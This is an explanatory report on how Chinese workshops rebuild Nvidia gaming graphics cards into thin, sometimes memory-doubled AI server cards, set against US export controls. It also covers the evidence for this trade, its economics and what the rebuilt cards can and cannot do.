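# Gaming chips rebuilt for AI servers, and the limits of software controls against skilled hardware attackers

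## What is on a graphics card, and which chips does the United States restrict?

Since late 2023, workshops in China have made rebuilt cards by removing the processor and memory from Nvidia gaming graphics cards and soldering both onto new circuit boards that fit AI servers. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, described the work soon after the United States put the fastest gaming card under export control, and noted that pictures of the work were circulating on Tieba, a Chinese web forum.

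The United States restricts which AI chips Chinese buyers may have, and some lawmakers and researchers want exported chips to report their location, or want a way to switch them off after sale. These controls would be in hardware that the buyer holds. A workshop that can move a processor to a new board can leave behind any controls on the old one, so how well each control works depends heavily on which part of the card it is on.

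### The parts of a gaming card

The computing happens on the die, a thin rectangle of silicon. The die in Nvidia's RTX 4090, the card at the centre of the early trade, is code-named AD102 and has an area of about 600 square millimetres. The die's contacts are far too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts it on a small carrier that spreads the connections out to a grid of solder balls underneath. The die and carrier together are called the package. The solder balls attach the package to the board, and a workshop with the right equipment can remove the package intact.

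The board supplies power and connections. The memory chips sit around the package and hold the data that the processor is working on. On a graphics card, this memory is called video memory, or VRAM. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) lists 24 gigabytes for the RTX 4090, on a connection 384 bits wide. The card has twelve two-gigabyte chips, each with 32 data lines to the processor. They are separate components, soldered to the board like the package. The die does not fix the total at 24 gigabytes. Nvidia's workstation card with the same die has 48 because its board carries memory on both sides.

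A much smaller chip on the board stores the firmware, the low-level software that starts the card and sets its clock speeds, power limit and memory configuration. Power circuits convert the 12 volts from the computer's power supply to about one volt, at hundreds of amperes, because the card draws up to 450 watts. The cooler sits on top and is the bulkiest part. On most RTX 4090s it is at least three expansion slots wide, and its fans blow warm air around inside a desktop case. Servers pack cards side by side and move air from front to back, so a card with this kind of cooler wastes space and overheats the cards beside it.

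### How a data-centre accelerator differs

An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 or H200 has its memory inside the same package as the processor, rather than in a ring of chips on the board. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies that sit next to the processor on a shared base with thousands of very short connections. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with roughly one terabyte a second for the RTX 4090. Because the memory is in the package, nobody can enlarge it by designing a board with room for more chips.

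The other big difference is how the chips connect to each other. Developers train large AI models on thousands of processors at once, and these have to exchange results at every step. Counting both directions, an H100 transfers 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's private connection between accelerators. The RTX 4090 has no NVLink and relies on PCI Express, the ordinary slot in a computer, which carries about 64.

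### Why a gaming processor can run AI at all

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Modern gaming processors have circuits for this, which games use to sharpen images. Nvidia calls them tensor cores, and the RTX 4090 has 512. Nvidia uses the same die, the AD102, in the RTX 4090, in the L40 and L40S for servers, and in the RTX 6000 Ada for workstations. The same AI software runs on all four cards.

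The gaming version's limits come mainly from the parts around the die, such as the memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Engineers can compress it to half a byte per parameter, or 35 gigabytes, which is too much for a 24-gigabyte card but fits on a 48-gigabyte one with room to spare. Memory also limits speed. The processor has to read all the parameters to produce each fragment of text, so at one terabyte a second it can't give a single user more than about 29 fragments a second from the compressed model, however fast its arithmetic.

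A buyer can split a model across several gaming cards, but the cards then exchange data over PCI Express, and Nvidia's driver for the RTX 4090 also turns off direct transfers between cards. A new board can change the amount of memory and the shape of the cooler, but it can't add NVLink because the die has no circuits for it. These processors are therefore much better suited to running finished models and small training jobs than to training the largest models.

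### Identity keys, attestation and signed firmware

Proposals for tracking or disabling chips rest on three pieces of cryptography.

An identity key is a secret number, unique to each chip, that the manufacturer typically burns permanently into the die. The key never leaves the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip.

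Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. A verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip signs that number along with a fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier compares the fingerprint with the values it expects. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old answer.

The maker protects the firmware by signing each release with a private key that it keeps secret. The owner of a card can overwrite the firmware chip, but the processor checks the signature and will not run the new contents unless the maker signed them.

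The identity key and the signature check thus sit in the silicon, while the firmware usually sits in a separate chip on the board.

### From the first controls to the RTX 4090

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules for the US Department of Commerce, announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The bureau's later *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". A chip needed a licence if its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips both exceeded set thresholds. Nvidia slowed the links on its two leading accelerators and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. According to Data Center Dynamics, it sold hundreds of thousands of these chips.

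In October 2023 the bureau closed that route. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the new rule dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

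The processing measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The RTX 4090 performs 660.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 5,286, above the limit of 4,800. In a filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) therefore listed the RTX 4090 among the products that would need a licence for export to China, alongside the A100, H100, L40S and others.

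The rule was to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied at once to chips with a score of 4,800 or more "designed or marketed for datacenters", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This did not include the RTX 4090, a gaming card, so Nvidia had more than three weeks left to ship it. According to Data Center Dynamics, which gave no figures, Nvidia was believed to have given priority to shipping RTX 4090s and loose AD102 processors to China before the ban, and large Chinese internet companies were believed to have tried to stockpile what they could. A supply of legally imported cards would explain why the workshops had so much to work with so soon.

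The rules have also since been more lenient towards gaming chips. The density test does not apply to a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, provided the total score stays under 4,800. Above that score, there is a licence exception. The 2024 wording of the bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes the strongest data-centre chips from this exception, but not gaming chips.

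### Cards and chips made for China

Nvidia then designed a gaming card to fit under the limit. The RTX 4090D has 114 of the die's processing blocks switched on, compared with 128 in the RTX 4090, and scores 4,707. Tom's Hardware put it at roughly 10 percent slower in AI work and added that owners could overclock it to match the original. Both cards have 24 gigabytes of memory running at the same speed. The two are nearly interchangeable for a workshop that wants to add more memory around the processor.

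The RTX 5090D followed in January 2025. According to Nvidia's specifications, it has the same 32 gigabytes of memory as the full RTX 5090, but its advertised AI speed is 29 percent lower, at 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352. A second version, released that August, has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Nvidia also made an accelerator for China, the H20, with weak arithmetic and a great deal of fast memory. It was legal until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed a licence. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. (The bureau had meanwhile placed HBM itself under control in December 2024.)

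| Chip | TPP score | Memory | Memory speed | Position for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | 24 GB, on the board | 1.0 TB/s | Over the limit since November 2023 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 24 GB, on the board | 1.0 TB/s | Under the 2023 limit by design |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 96 GB, in the package | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB, in the package | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

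The H20 has less than half the RTX 4090's score but four times its memory, which the score doesn't reflect because it measures arithmetic. Later rules also count memory speed, but none of these processor thresholds limits memory capacity, which is what a new board can increase.

### What stands in December 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The bureau implemented this in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. For chips with a score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now judge each application for China on its merits instead of presuming denial. The conditions are strict: shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples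 before export, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy. They also doubt that anyone can audit the conditions once the chips are in China, where owners can redirect them and shell companies can hide who is using them. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, Eastland reported in Business Standard in early December.

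Since 19 November 2026, the newest rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Data-centre companies in Singapore and its neighbours had been able to buy these chips without a licence for more than two years, and US officials came to see the region as a channel for diversion, the movement of controlled chips to places or users that their export terms forbid. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for end users with US headquarters, on condition of monthly reports listing products, quantities and destinations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings among preapproved entities.

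The same rule covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of that threshold to about 750 H100s. The threshold would equal about 2,270 RTX 4090s. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licence requirement that the government never enforced.

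Congress may soon add to these restrictions. Eastland reports that its leaders have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking equipment that foreign companies can sell to China.

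The November changes left in place an older provision that applies to the workshops. National Law Review explains that, under the bureau's worldwide rule on foreign-made products, a controlled chip remains controlled after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server. Moving an RTX 4090's processor to a Chinese board therefore does not release it from US export law.

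## How are gaming cards rebuilt for AI servers?

In 2025 the video creator Ajian Talk showed the inside of a Shenzhen production line on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. A firm called "CT" takes new RTX 5090s out of their retail boxes there, turns them into server cards and sells them as "Turbo" cards. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes stacks of these boxes in storage, from gaming brands such as Zotac, Palit and Inno3D, although US rules allow only the slower "D" versions into China.

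### Along the production line

Workers first test each gaming card unmodified to check that its processor and memory are stable. Otherwise, if a fault turned up later, it would be hard to tell whether it came from the original card or from the rebuilding. CT discards the cards that fail this test. The video's host adds that the firm keeps only the best-performing processors, contrary to an online rumour that cards of this type contain inferior ones. That claim would help sell the cards, and no outsider seems to have checked it.

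Workers then take off the three-fan cooler and remove the processor and memory chips. The solder contacts are underneath these parts, where a soldering iron can't reach, so the firm uses rework stations, machines that heat a part until all its contacts melt and then lift it away. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc tìm cách qua mặt Mỹ để sở hữu chip* points out that the wrong heat can ruin the processor, the memory or the joints. A workshop can lose a lot of money this way, especially if it ruins the processor, which is the part the rebuild is meant to save.

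Parts removed from the old board have uneven remnants of solder on them. Workers clean these off and give each part a new grid of solder balls, a process called reballing. The balls must be even so that the part sits flat on the new board, because a single contact that doesn't touch its pad can stop the card from working.

The new board is CT's own two-slot design. Machines place its components, from capacitors to power connectors, to within 15 microns, about a fifth of the width of a human hair. The board then goes through a reflow oven, which melts the solder. Nitrogen fills the oven to keep out oxygen, because oxidised solder makes poor joints. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* also mentions a visual inspection system that checks the alignment of the parts afterwards.

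Workers fit a blower cooler, a metal backplate and a server-style end bracket, then run the card for 24 hours with repeated power cycles. The package and the board expand and contract by different amounts, which strains the joints between them every time the card heats or cools. A badly formed joint is therefore likely to fail early, so the firm has a chance to find it in Shenzhen before the card goes into a customer's server. A day of testing is little guide to how the good joints will hold up after two years.

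The amount of manual work probably differs between workshops. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* describes CT's line as almost entirely automated. *Leaked Video Shows How Chinese Factories Are Stripping RTX 5090 GPUs* describes October 2026 footage of a similar operation, where technicians remove chips at their stations.

### Why servers need a thinner card

Unmodified gaming cards can do the same AI work, so factories rebuild them mostly to save space and manage airflow. The bulkiest RTX 4090s take up four expansion slots, while a typical blower card takes up two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. A chassis with sixteen slots of space can hold four of the bulkiest cards or eight blower cards, so the same main board, processors, power supplies and rack space can serve twice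 as many graphics processors.

Eight cards at 600 watts each give off 4.8 kilowatts, about as much as three electric room heaters, and gaming coolers would leave much of that heat inside the case. A blower has one fan, shaped like a small waterwheel, which pulls air in at one end and pushes it through the cooler and out the back of the server. It is louder and usually the worse choice for a single card in a desktop, but it works well when cards sit side by side.

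The power plug is a smaller problem, but it also requires a new board. On most gaming cards the plug sticks out of the top edge, and the cable needs about 35 millimetres of clearance to bend safely. Too sharp a bend can melt the connector. Server cases often lack that room. Khan reports in *GeForce RTX 5090 Reportedly Has Easy Availability In China* that, according to the video maker, the new boards have the plug at the end instead.

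*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports tests of its training software on a server with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards, each with 24 GB of memory, but doesn't specify whether the cards were rebuilt. The cards exchanged data at 32 GB a second over PCI Express, compared with 200 GB a second over NVLink in a second server with eight A800s.

Before the ban, Manli, MSI and AFOX already sold blower versions of the RTX 4090 in small numbers. Chinese buyers could hardly find one after the ban, so the workshops made their own from the gaming cards that were still around.

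### Doubling the memory

Some workshops go further and use the new board to add memory. The standard RTX 4090 has one memory chip on each of its processor's twelve memory channels:

12 chips × 2 GB = 24 GB

The chips can also work in a mode in which each uses only 16 data lines instead of 32. Two chips can then share a channel, one on the front of the board and one behind it on the back, an arrangement that engineers call clamshell:

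24 chips × 2 GB = 48 GB

The number of data lines stays the same, so the card holds twice as much data but reads it no faster. It reads roughly one terabyte a second, which limits a model that fills all 48 GB to about 21 fragments of text a second for a single user. The extra memory is still worthwhile for many buyers, because a model that doesn't fit in memory runs far more slowly or not at all.

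The standard RTX 4090 board has no places for memory chips on the back, so this upgrade requires a new board. The card also needs altered firmware to use the extra memory.

The best evidence that such cards work is a teardown by the Russian YouTube channel My Computer, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The reviewer opened a 48 GB card, which he linked to the Chinese manufacturer Peladin, and found memory on both sides, with thermal pads and a backplate to cool the chips on the back. The card worked in Windows with Nvidia's ordinary drivers. During half an hour of heavy graphics load, the processor held about 2.7 GHz at 70°C, with the memory at 86°C. The fan ran at more than 5,000 revolutions a minute and reached 65 decibels. The reviewer also ran language models on the card. He tested only one card for a short time,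 and it came from XON, a shop that sells them, but the teardown is much better evidence than a sales listing.

Workshops can buy the board in a kit, so only the kit makers need to know how to design one. Chinese sellers offer the kit for about $142, according to Tom's Hardware, with a two-sided board, most of the small components already in place, and a blower cooler. The buyer supplies the processor and memory and solders them on, which one skilled person with good equipment can do. VIK-on, a Russian repair technician, did this on video with the processor and twelve memory chips from an MSI gaming card, plus additional memory from broken cards. Harper, in *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, calls it a high-risk job that succeeded because of VIK-on's experience. Harper says the board arrived with the altered firmware already on it, while Tom's Hardware says VIK-on loaded it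 himself.

It is less clear who designed the board. The Russian reviewer thought the Peladin board looked like one for the RTX 3090, an older card with memory on both sides. UNIKO's Hardware (2025) disagrees, after comparing several 48 GB boards from Chinese teardown videos. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 each need a supply voltage that the other lacks, so an adapted RTX 3090 board seems unlikely. The power circuits on the 48 GB boards resemble those on two blower versions of the ordinary 24 GB card, and the memory layout resembles that of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada workstation card. UNIKO's Hardware concludes that someone combined the two into a new design, in at least two main variants, and kept revising it. It also notes that early cards needed a special driver and later ones did not. Its conclusion about the design is inferred from photographs of circuit boards, but the supply voltage argument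 is hard to refute.

### From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090

The first public evidence appeared in November 2023, when a user of Baidu's Tieba forum posted photographs from a factory that was stripping RTX 4090s. The photographs showed pallets of Gainward and Palit cards, and later ones showed cards from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. Wccftech counted several hundred Palit cards in a single picture. Workers moved the processors and memory to what the forum user called a "special reference" board, and the factory sold the bare boards and coolers, sometimes for less than $50. It had reportedly received the cards before the ban took effect. Harper reported in *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* that workshops soon did the same with the RTX 3090. That card is much slower than the 4090 but has the same 24 GB of memory, which matters more than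 speed for some AI work.

The RTX 4090D, Nvidia's slower version for China, came next. By January 2024 factories were testing batches of it, though one manager doubted that it was powerful enough to train large language models. Yet Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that AutoDL, a Chinese server rental company, was soon offering RTX 4090Ds with 48 GB of memory and RTX 4080 Supers with 32 GB. According to Notebookcheck, these cards appeared on the Chinese market in June of that year. The extra memory apparently made up for the lower speed, at least for customers who wanted to run models rather than train them.

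In the RTX 50 series, rebuilt cards appeared within months of the originals. TechPowerUp dates a blower version of the RTX 5090D to mid-April 2025 and the first "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo" cards to about six weeks later, before Ajian Talk's video. Rebuilt versions of cheaper models followed. In December 2025 a Chinese repair technician said that RTX 5080s with 32 GB were already common, according to Maruccia's *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware found blower versions of the RTX 5080, 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti for sale on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. The trade in older cards also continues. Hardwareluxx's *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* reported in August 2026 that more and more plain RTX 4080s with 32 GB were reaching the Chinese market.

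The most recent footage of a production line dates from October 2026. HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, shared it on X, and the original has since disappeared. The footage shows hundreds of RTX 5090s, some in pieces and others being tested after the rebuild. *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) lists PNY, Gigabyte and Asus among the brands, along with Nvidia's Founders Edition, and reports that the memory seems to stay at the standard 32 GB. The largest operation on film was therefore apparently still doing the simpler kind of rebuild three years after the Tieba photographs.

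| Card | Memory channels | Memory as sold | With 2 GB chips on both sides | Evidence for the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 12 | 24 GB (1 GB chips on both sides) | 48 GB | Mentions in the trade press |
| RTX 4080 and 4080 Super | 8 | 16 GB | 32 GB | Rental and sale listings |
| RTX 4090 | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB | Teardowns and tests |
| RTX 4090D | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB | Rental and resale offers |
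| RTX 5080 | 8 | 16 GB | 32 GB | A technician's statement |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 32 GB | 64 GB | Rumours |

### The 96 GB and 128 GB cards

Sellers have offered RTX 5090s with much more memory than this, and the same arithmetic helps check their claims. The largest offer dates from September 2025, when an account on X advertised what it called a 128 GB prototype for about $13,200, with a screenshot from Nvidia's monitoring tool listing the full 128 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* took the screenshot as proof that the card worked, but anyone can edit a screenshot. Sixteen channels with two chips each make 32 chips, so 128 GB would require 4 GB per chip, and the same article says that no manufacturer had announced a 4 GB chip. Kundu, in *This custom Nvidia RTX 5090 mod packs a jaw-dropping 128GB of VRAM*, puts the limit at 96 GB with the 3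 GB chips then available. Without a photograph of the board or an independent test, there is little reason to believe that the 128 GB card exists.

Earlier talk of a 96 GB RTX 4090 has the same problem. The card would again need 24 chips of 4 GB each, but TweakTown points out that its memory type, GDDR6X, holds at most 2 GB per chip.

An RTX 5090 with 96 GB is more plausible, because Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell workstation card uses the same die and has that much memory, in 32 chips of 3 GB. In September 2026 Shenzhen Suqiao, an established hardware manufacturer, listed a 96 GB RTX 5090 on Alibaba for $3,888, less than an unmodified card cost in the United States. But the seller gave the memory type as GDDR6X, which could reach only 64 GB on this processor even if the processor supported it. The listed data rate fits an even older memory type. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX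 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* treats the listing as doubtful for these reasons, and Hardwareluxx's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* adds that nobody has tested the card independently.

A second offer, in November 2026, came with somewhat better evidence. A seller in Changsha posted a photograph of an RTX 5090 board with sixteen 3 GB chips on one side, for a total of 48 GB. The other sixteen chips needed for 96 GB would have to be on the back, which the photograph doesn't show. The seller also offers the board design and altered firmware, but only to companies that disclose their business and sign a confidentiality agreement. VIK-on expects the firmware to be the main obstacle, according to *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 получила 96 ГБ памяти*. A working 96 GB card could well appear, and may already exist privately, but nobody outside the trade has yet shown one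 running.

### How strong is the evidence?

Quite different kinds of evidence establish beyond reasonable doubt that workshops take these cards apart in quantity. The photographs and videos show the stock and the work but not who buys the cards, and a film made with a firm's cooperation shows what the firm wants people to see. The October 2026 footage looks less like advertising, since someone took the original down, but commentators have inferred more from it than it shows. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* suggests that Chinese factories "probably" convert thousands of cards a day, a guess that footage of a few hundred cards can't support. CafeF's *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip* more carefully notes that the video doesn't prove that the workshops caused the worldwide shortage of RTX 5090s or that Nvidia supplied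 the workshops.

Newspaper interviews provide some information about the customers. In January 2024 the Financial Times spoke to factory managers and chip buyers, and one manager said that his workers had dismantled more than 4,000 cards in a month. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) relays the newspaper's finding that the buyers were mainly listed companies and small AI laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* adds that these customers had not stockpiled enough proper accelerators before the October 2023 controls. The managers had a reason to exaggerate how busy they were, but they were describing their own work, and the reporters could question them about it. The American YouTube channel Gamers Nexus later spent three weeks in Asia filming smugglers,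 middlemen and repair shops. Its film *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* shows the repair shops building cards with parts from defective Nvidia products, so new gaming cards are not the only source of processors.

Physical evidence has also turned up outside China. The repair shop Northridge Fix opened an RTX 4090 that a customer had bought on eBay and found no processor or memory inside. Its technician said that such cards arrive all the time. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* attributes most of them to Chinese workshops that sell the leftovers. That fits the bare boards on sale in 2023, but an empty card can also come from ordinary fraud. Club386's *eBay seller finds missing GPU and memory* describes a buyer who removed the processor and all 16 memory chips from an RTX 5090, then returned the card for a refund.

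There is less evidence that rebuilt cards are used in servers. The user who found the enlarged cards on AutoDL posted no pictures or performance figures. In 2025, Chinese data centres with too much idle equipment were selling off 48 GB RTX 4090Ds. This suggests that they had bought the cards for AI work, though Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, was unsure whether the cards had ever been used.

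None of these sources gives a failure rate. Workshops know how many processors they ruin during removal and how many cards fail the 24-hour test, and server operators know how many cards fail in the first year, but neither group has published the numbers. The closest evidence is one company's statement, relayed by the maker of the 2025 video, that none of the nearly 1,000 RTX 5090s and 4090s it had deployed had suffered a melted power connector, which covers only one kind of fault over an unknown period. Neither Nvidia nor the original card maker gives a warranty on rebuilt cards, so failed cards don't show up in their returns, and buyers have to rely on whatever the workshop promises.

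## How much AI computing do rebuilt cards supply, and does the work pay?

The best output figures come from the weeks after the RTX 4090 ban. A factory manager told the Financial Times of handling more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware. China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI* reports that the newspaper's sources, two factory managers and two chip buyers, put the output of factories and workshops across China at thousands of cards a month. If that is right, this one factory accounted for a large share of the total. The December increase could reflect a rush to use up a stock of cards, so that month may have been unusually busy.

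Most of these cards had probably entered China lawfully before the ban took effect, since Data Center Dynamics described the factories as converting the RTX 4090s that remained in the country. Rebuilding those cards, or an RTX 4090D, involves no smuggling. China does not forbid the trade in smuggled chips either. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there. The workshops' legal risk within China came from Nvidia. TrendForce cites industry sources who warned that modifying Nvidia's products would infringe its intellectual property.

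By contrast, Nvidia has never officially sold the RTX 5090 in China. The hundreds of cards in the October 2026 footage were probably diverted there, although *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* treats their origin as unknown.

### The cost of a 48 GB card

Tom's Hardware has worked out what it costs to turn an RTX 4090 into a 48 GB card, using prices in China for the kit and for twelve additional memory chips:

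$142 for the kit + 12 × $24 for memory = $430

$430 + $1,599 for the card at its US list price = $2,029

Finished 48 GB cards typically sold for around $3,320 in China, which leaves $1,291 after materials for wages, equipment, shipping and failures. This margin is generous enough that a workshop could ruin almost four cards in ten and still cover the cost of its materials, even if every failed rebuild destroyed the card and all the new parts.

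The profit estimate is weakest in assuming that a workshop can buy an RTX 4090 at the $1,599 list price. Tom's Hardware itself says a buyer would have to be lucky to get one at that price, and Wccftech reported prices close to $10,000 a card after the ban. If the rebuilt card sells for $3,320, the workshop can pay at most $2,890 for the gaming card, which leaves nothing for wages. At $2,500 a card, a failure rate of 12 percent is enough to eliminate the margin.

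A workshop that bought its cards early and cheaply still faces this problem, because it could sell them untouched at the current price. Rebuilding a card pays only if it raises the card's value by more than $430 plus the cost of labour and failures. When gaming cards are scarce everywhere, an unopened card may be worth more than a rebuilt one.

The price buyers will pay for a rebuilt card depends partly on the alternatives. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* put the 48 GB RTX 4090D at about $2,500 in China, compared with $7,000 for Nvidia's own 48 GB card, the RTX 6000 Ada. A workshop can charge far more than its materials cost and still be much cheaper than Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2025, when Chinese data centres were selling off their 48 GB RTX 4090Ds, the cards cost 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (roughly $2,700 to $5,500).

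Those sales also show that rebuilding a card can be profitable even when running it is not. A data centre needed to use more than 70 to 75 percent of its capacity to make money, but actual use was below 20 percent. Operators who rented out their cards could expect to take three to five years to recover what they had paid, so some preferred to sell. TweakTown found 32 GB RTX 4080 Supers for rent at three cents an hour, or $263 for a year of continuous use, before electricity. The rate is so low that it may have been a promotion, but it suggests that rental companies could charge very little.

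Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal* reports that in November 2026 an RTX 5090 cost about 50,000 yuan (some $7,500) in Shenzhen's main electronics market, down from a peak above 60,000 yuan. The card's US list price is $1,999. A workshop that ruins one of these processors by overheating it loses several times as much as it would have lost on an RTX 4090 at list price. If the workshop keeps the standard 32 GB of memory, the rebuilt card's only advantage is that it is thinner.

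Memory has also become more expensive, but this matters less. PC Gamer's *The memory crisis keeps getting worse* relayed a report that Nvidia was raising the price of its processor-and-memory bundles by 20 to 30 percent. If the twelve chips in the RTX 4090 example rose by 30 percent, the rebuild would cost another $86. Even if their price doubled, the extra $288 would be less than a quarter of the original margin.

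There are no reliable sale prices for rebuilt RTX 5090s, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. Nvidia's top workstation card, which has the same die and 96 GB of memory, can sell for $15,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*. That leaves the workshops some room for profit. They were still filling production lines in October, so they presumably made money, at least on cards they had bought before prices peaked.

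### What the cards can and can't do

A transplant doesn't change the processor. A rebuilt RTX 4090 therefore differs from an H100 in the same ways as the original gaming card, except that the gap in memory is smaller. These are Nvidia's figures, with the H100 in its fastest version:

| | RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB | H100 | H100 relative to the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 48 GB | 80 GB | 1.7 times |
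| Memory speed | 1.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.3 times |
| Connection to other chips | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 14 times |
| 8-bit operations per second | 661 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 3 times |
| 16-bit operations per second, with 32-bit totals | 165 trillion | 989 trillion | 6 times |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 700 W | 1.6 times |

The card looks quite different in the two rows for arithmetic. To multiply large tables of numbers, a processor adds up thousands of small products. If it keeps the running total in only 16 bits, it rounds many of them away, so developers who train models usually have it keep the total in 32 bits. Nvidia's gaming cards work at half speed in this mode, while its workstation card with the same die works at full speed. The slower speed is probably at least part of what the Financial Times meant when, in Data Center Dynamics' summary, it called gaming chips less capable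 of the high-precision calculations that training needs.

Running a finished model is a better use for the cards. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 35 GB leaves 13 GB free on a 48 GB card, which the server needs to keep track of conversations. The server can then answer several users at once, which makes the slow memory less of a handicap because each time the processor reads a parameter, it uses it for all of them.

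The cards are also useful for prefill alone, the stage in which the processor works through the user's whole prompt before the model produces an answer. The processor can apply each parameter to the entire prompt at once, so how long prefill takes depends mostly on arithmetic speed. Producing the answer depends mostly on memory speed. An RTX 4090 has more than twice the arithmetic speed of an H20 but a quarter of its memory speed, so a company with both could process prompts on the gaming cards and generate answers on the H20s. 聯合新聞網's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口* lists prompt processing among the simpler jobs that Chinese companies can use gaming and workstation chips for in 2026.

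Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a modest amount of further training, can also fit on one card. The developer leaves the original parameters as they are, in compressed form, and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. Training a whole model takes far more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a record of earlier corrections:

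48 GB ÷ 16 bytes = 3 billion parameters

24 GB ÷ 16 bytes = 1.5 billion parameters

In practice the limits are lower, because intermediate results also take up memory. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,120 GB, or at least 24 of the rebuilt cards. With that many cards, the connections between them become a serious problem.

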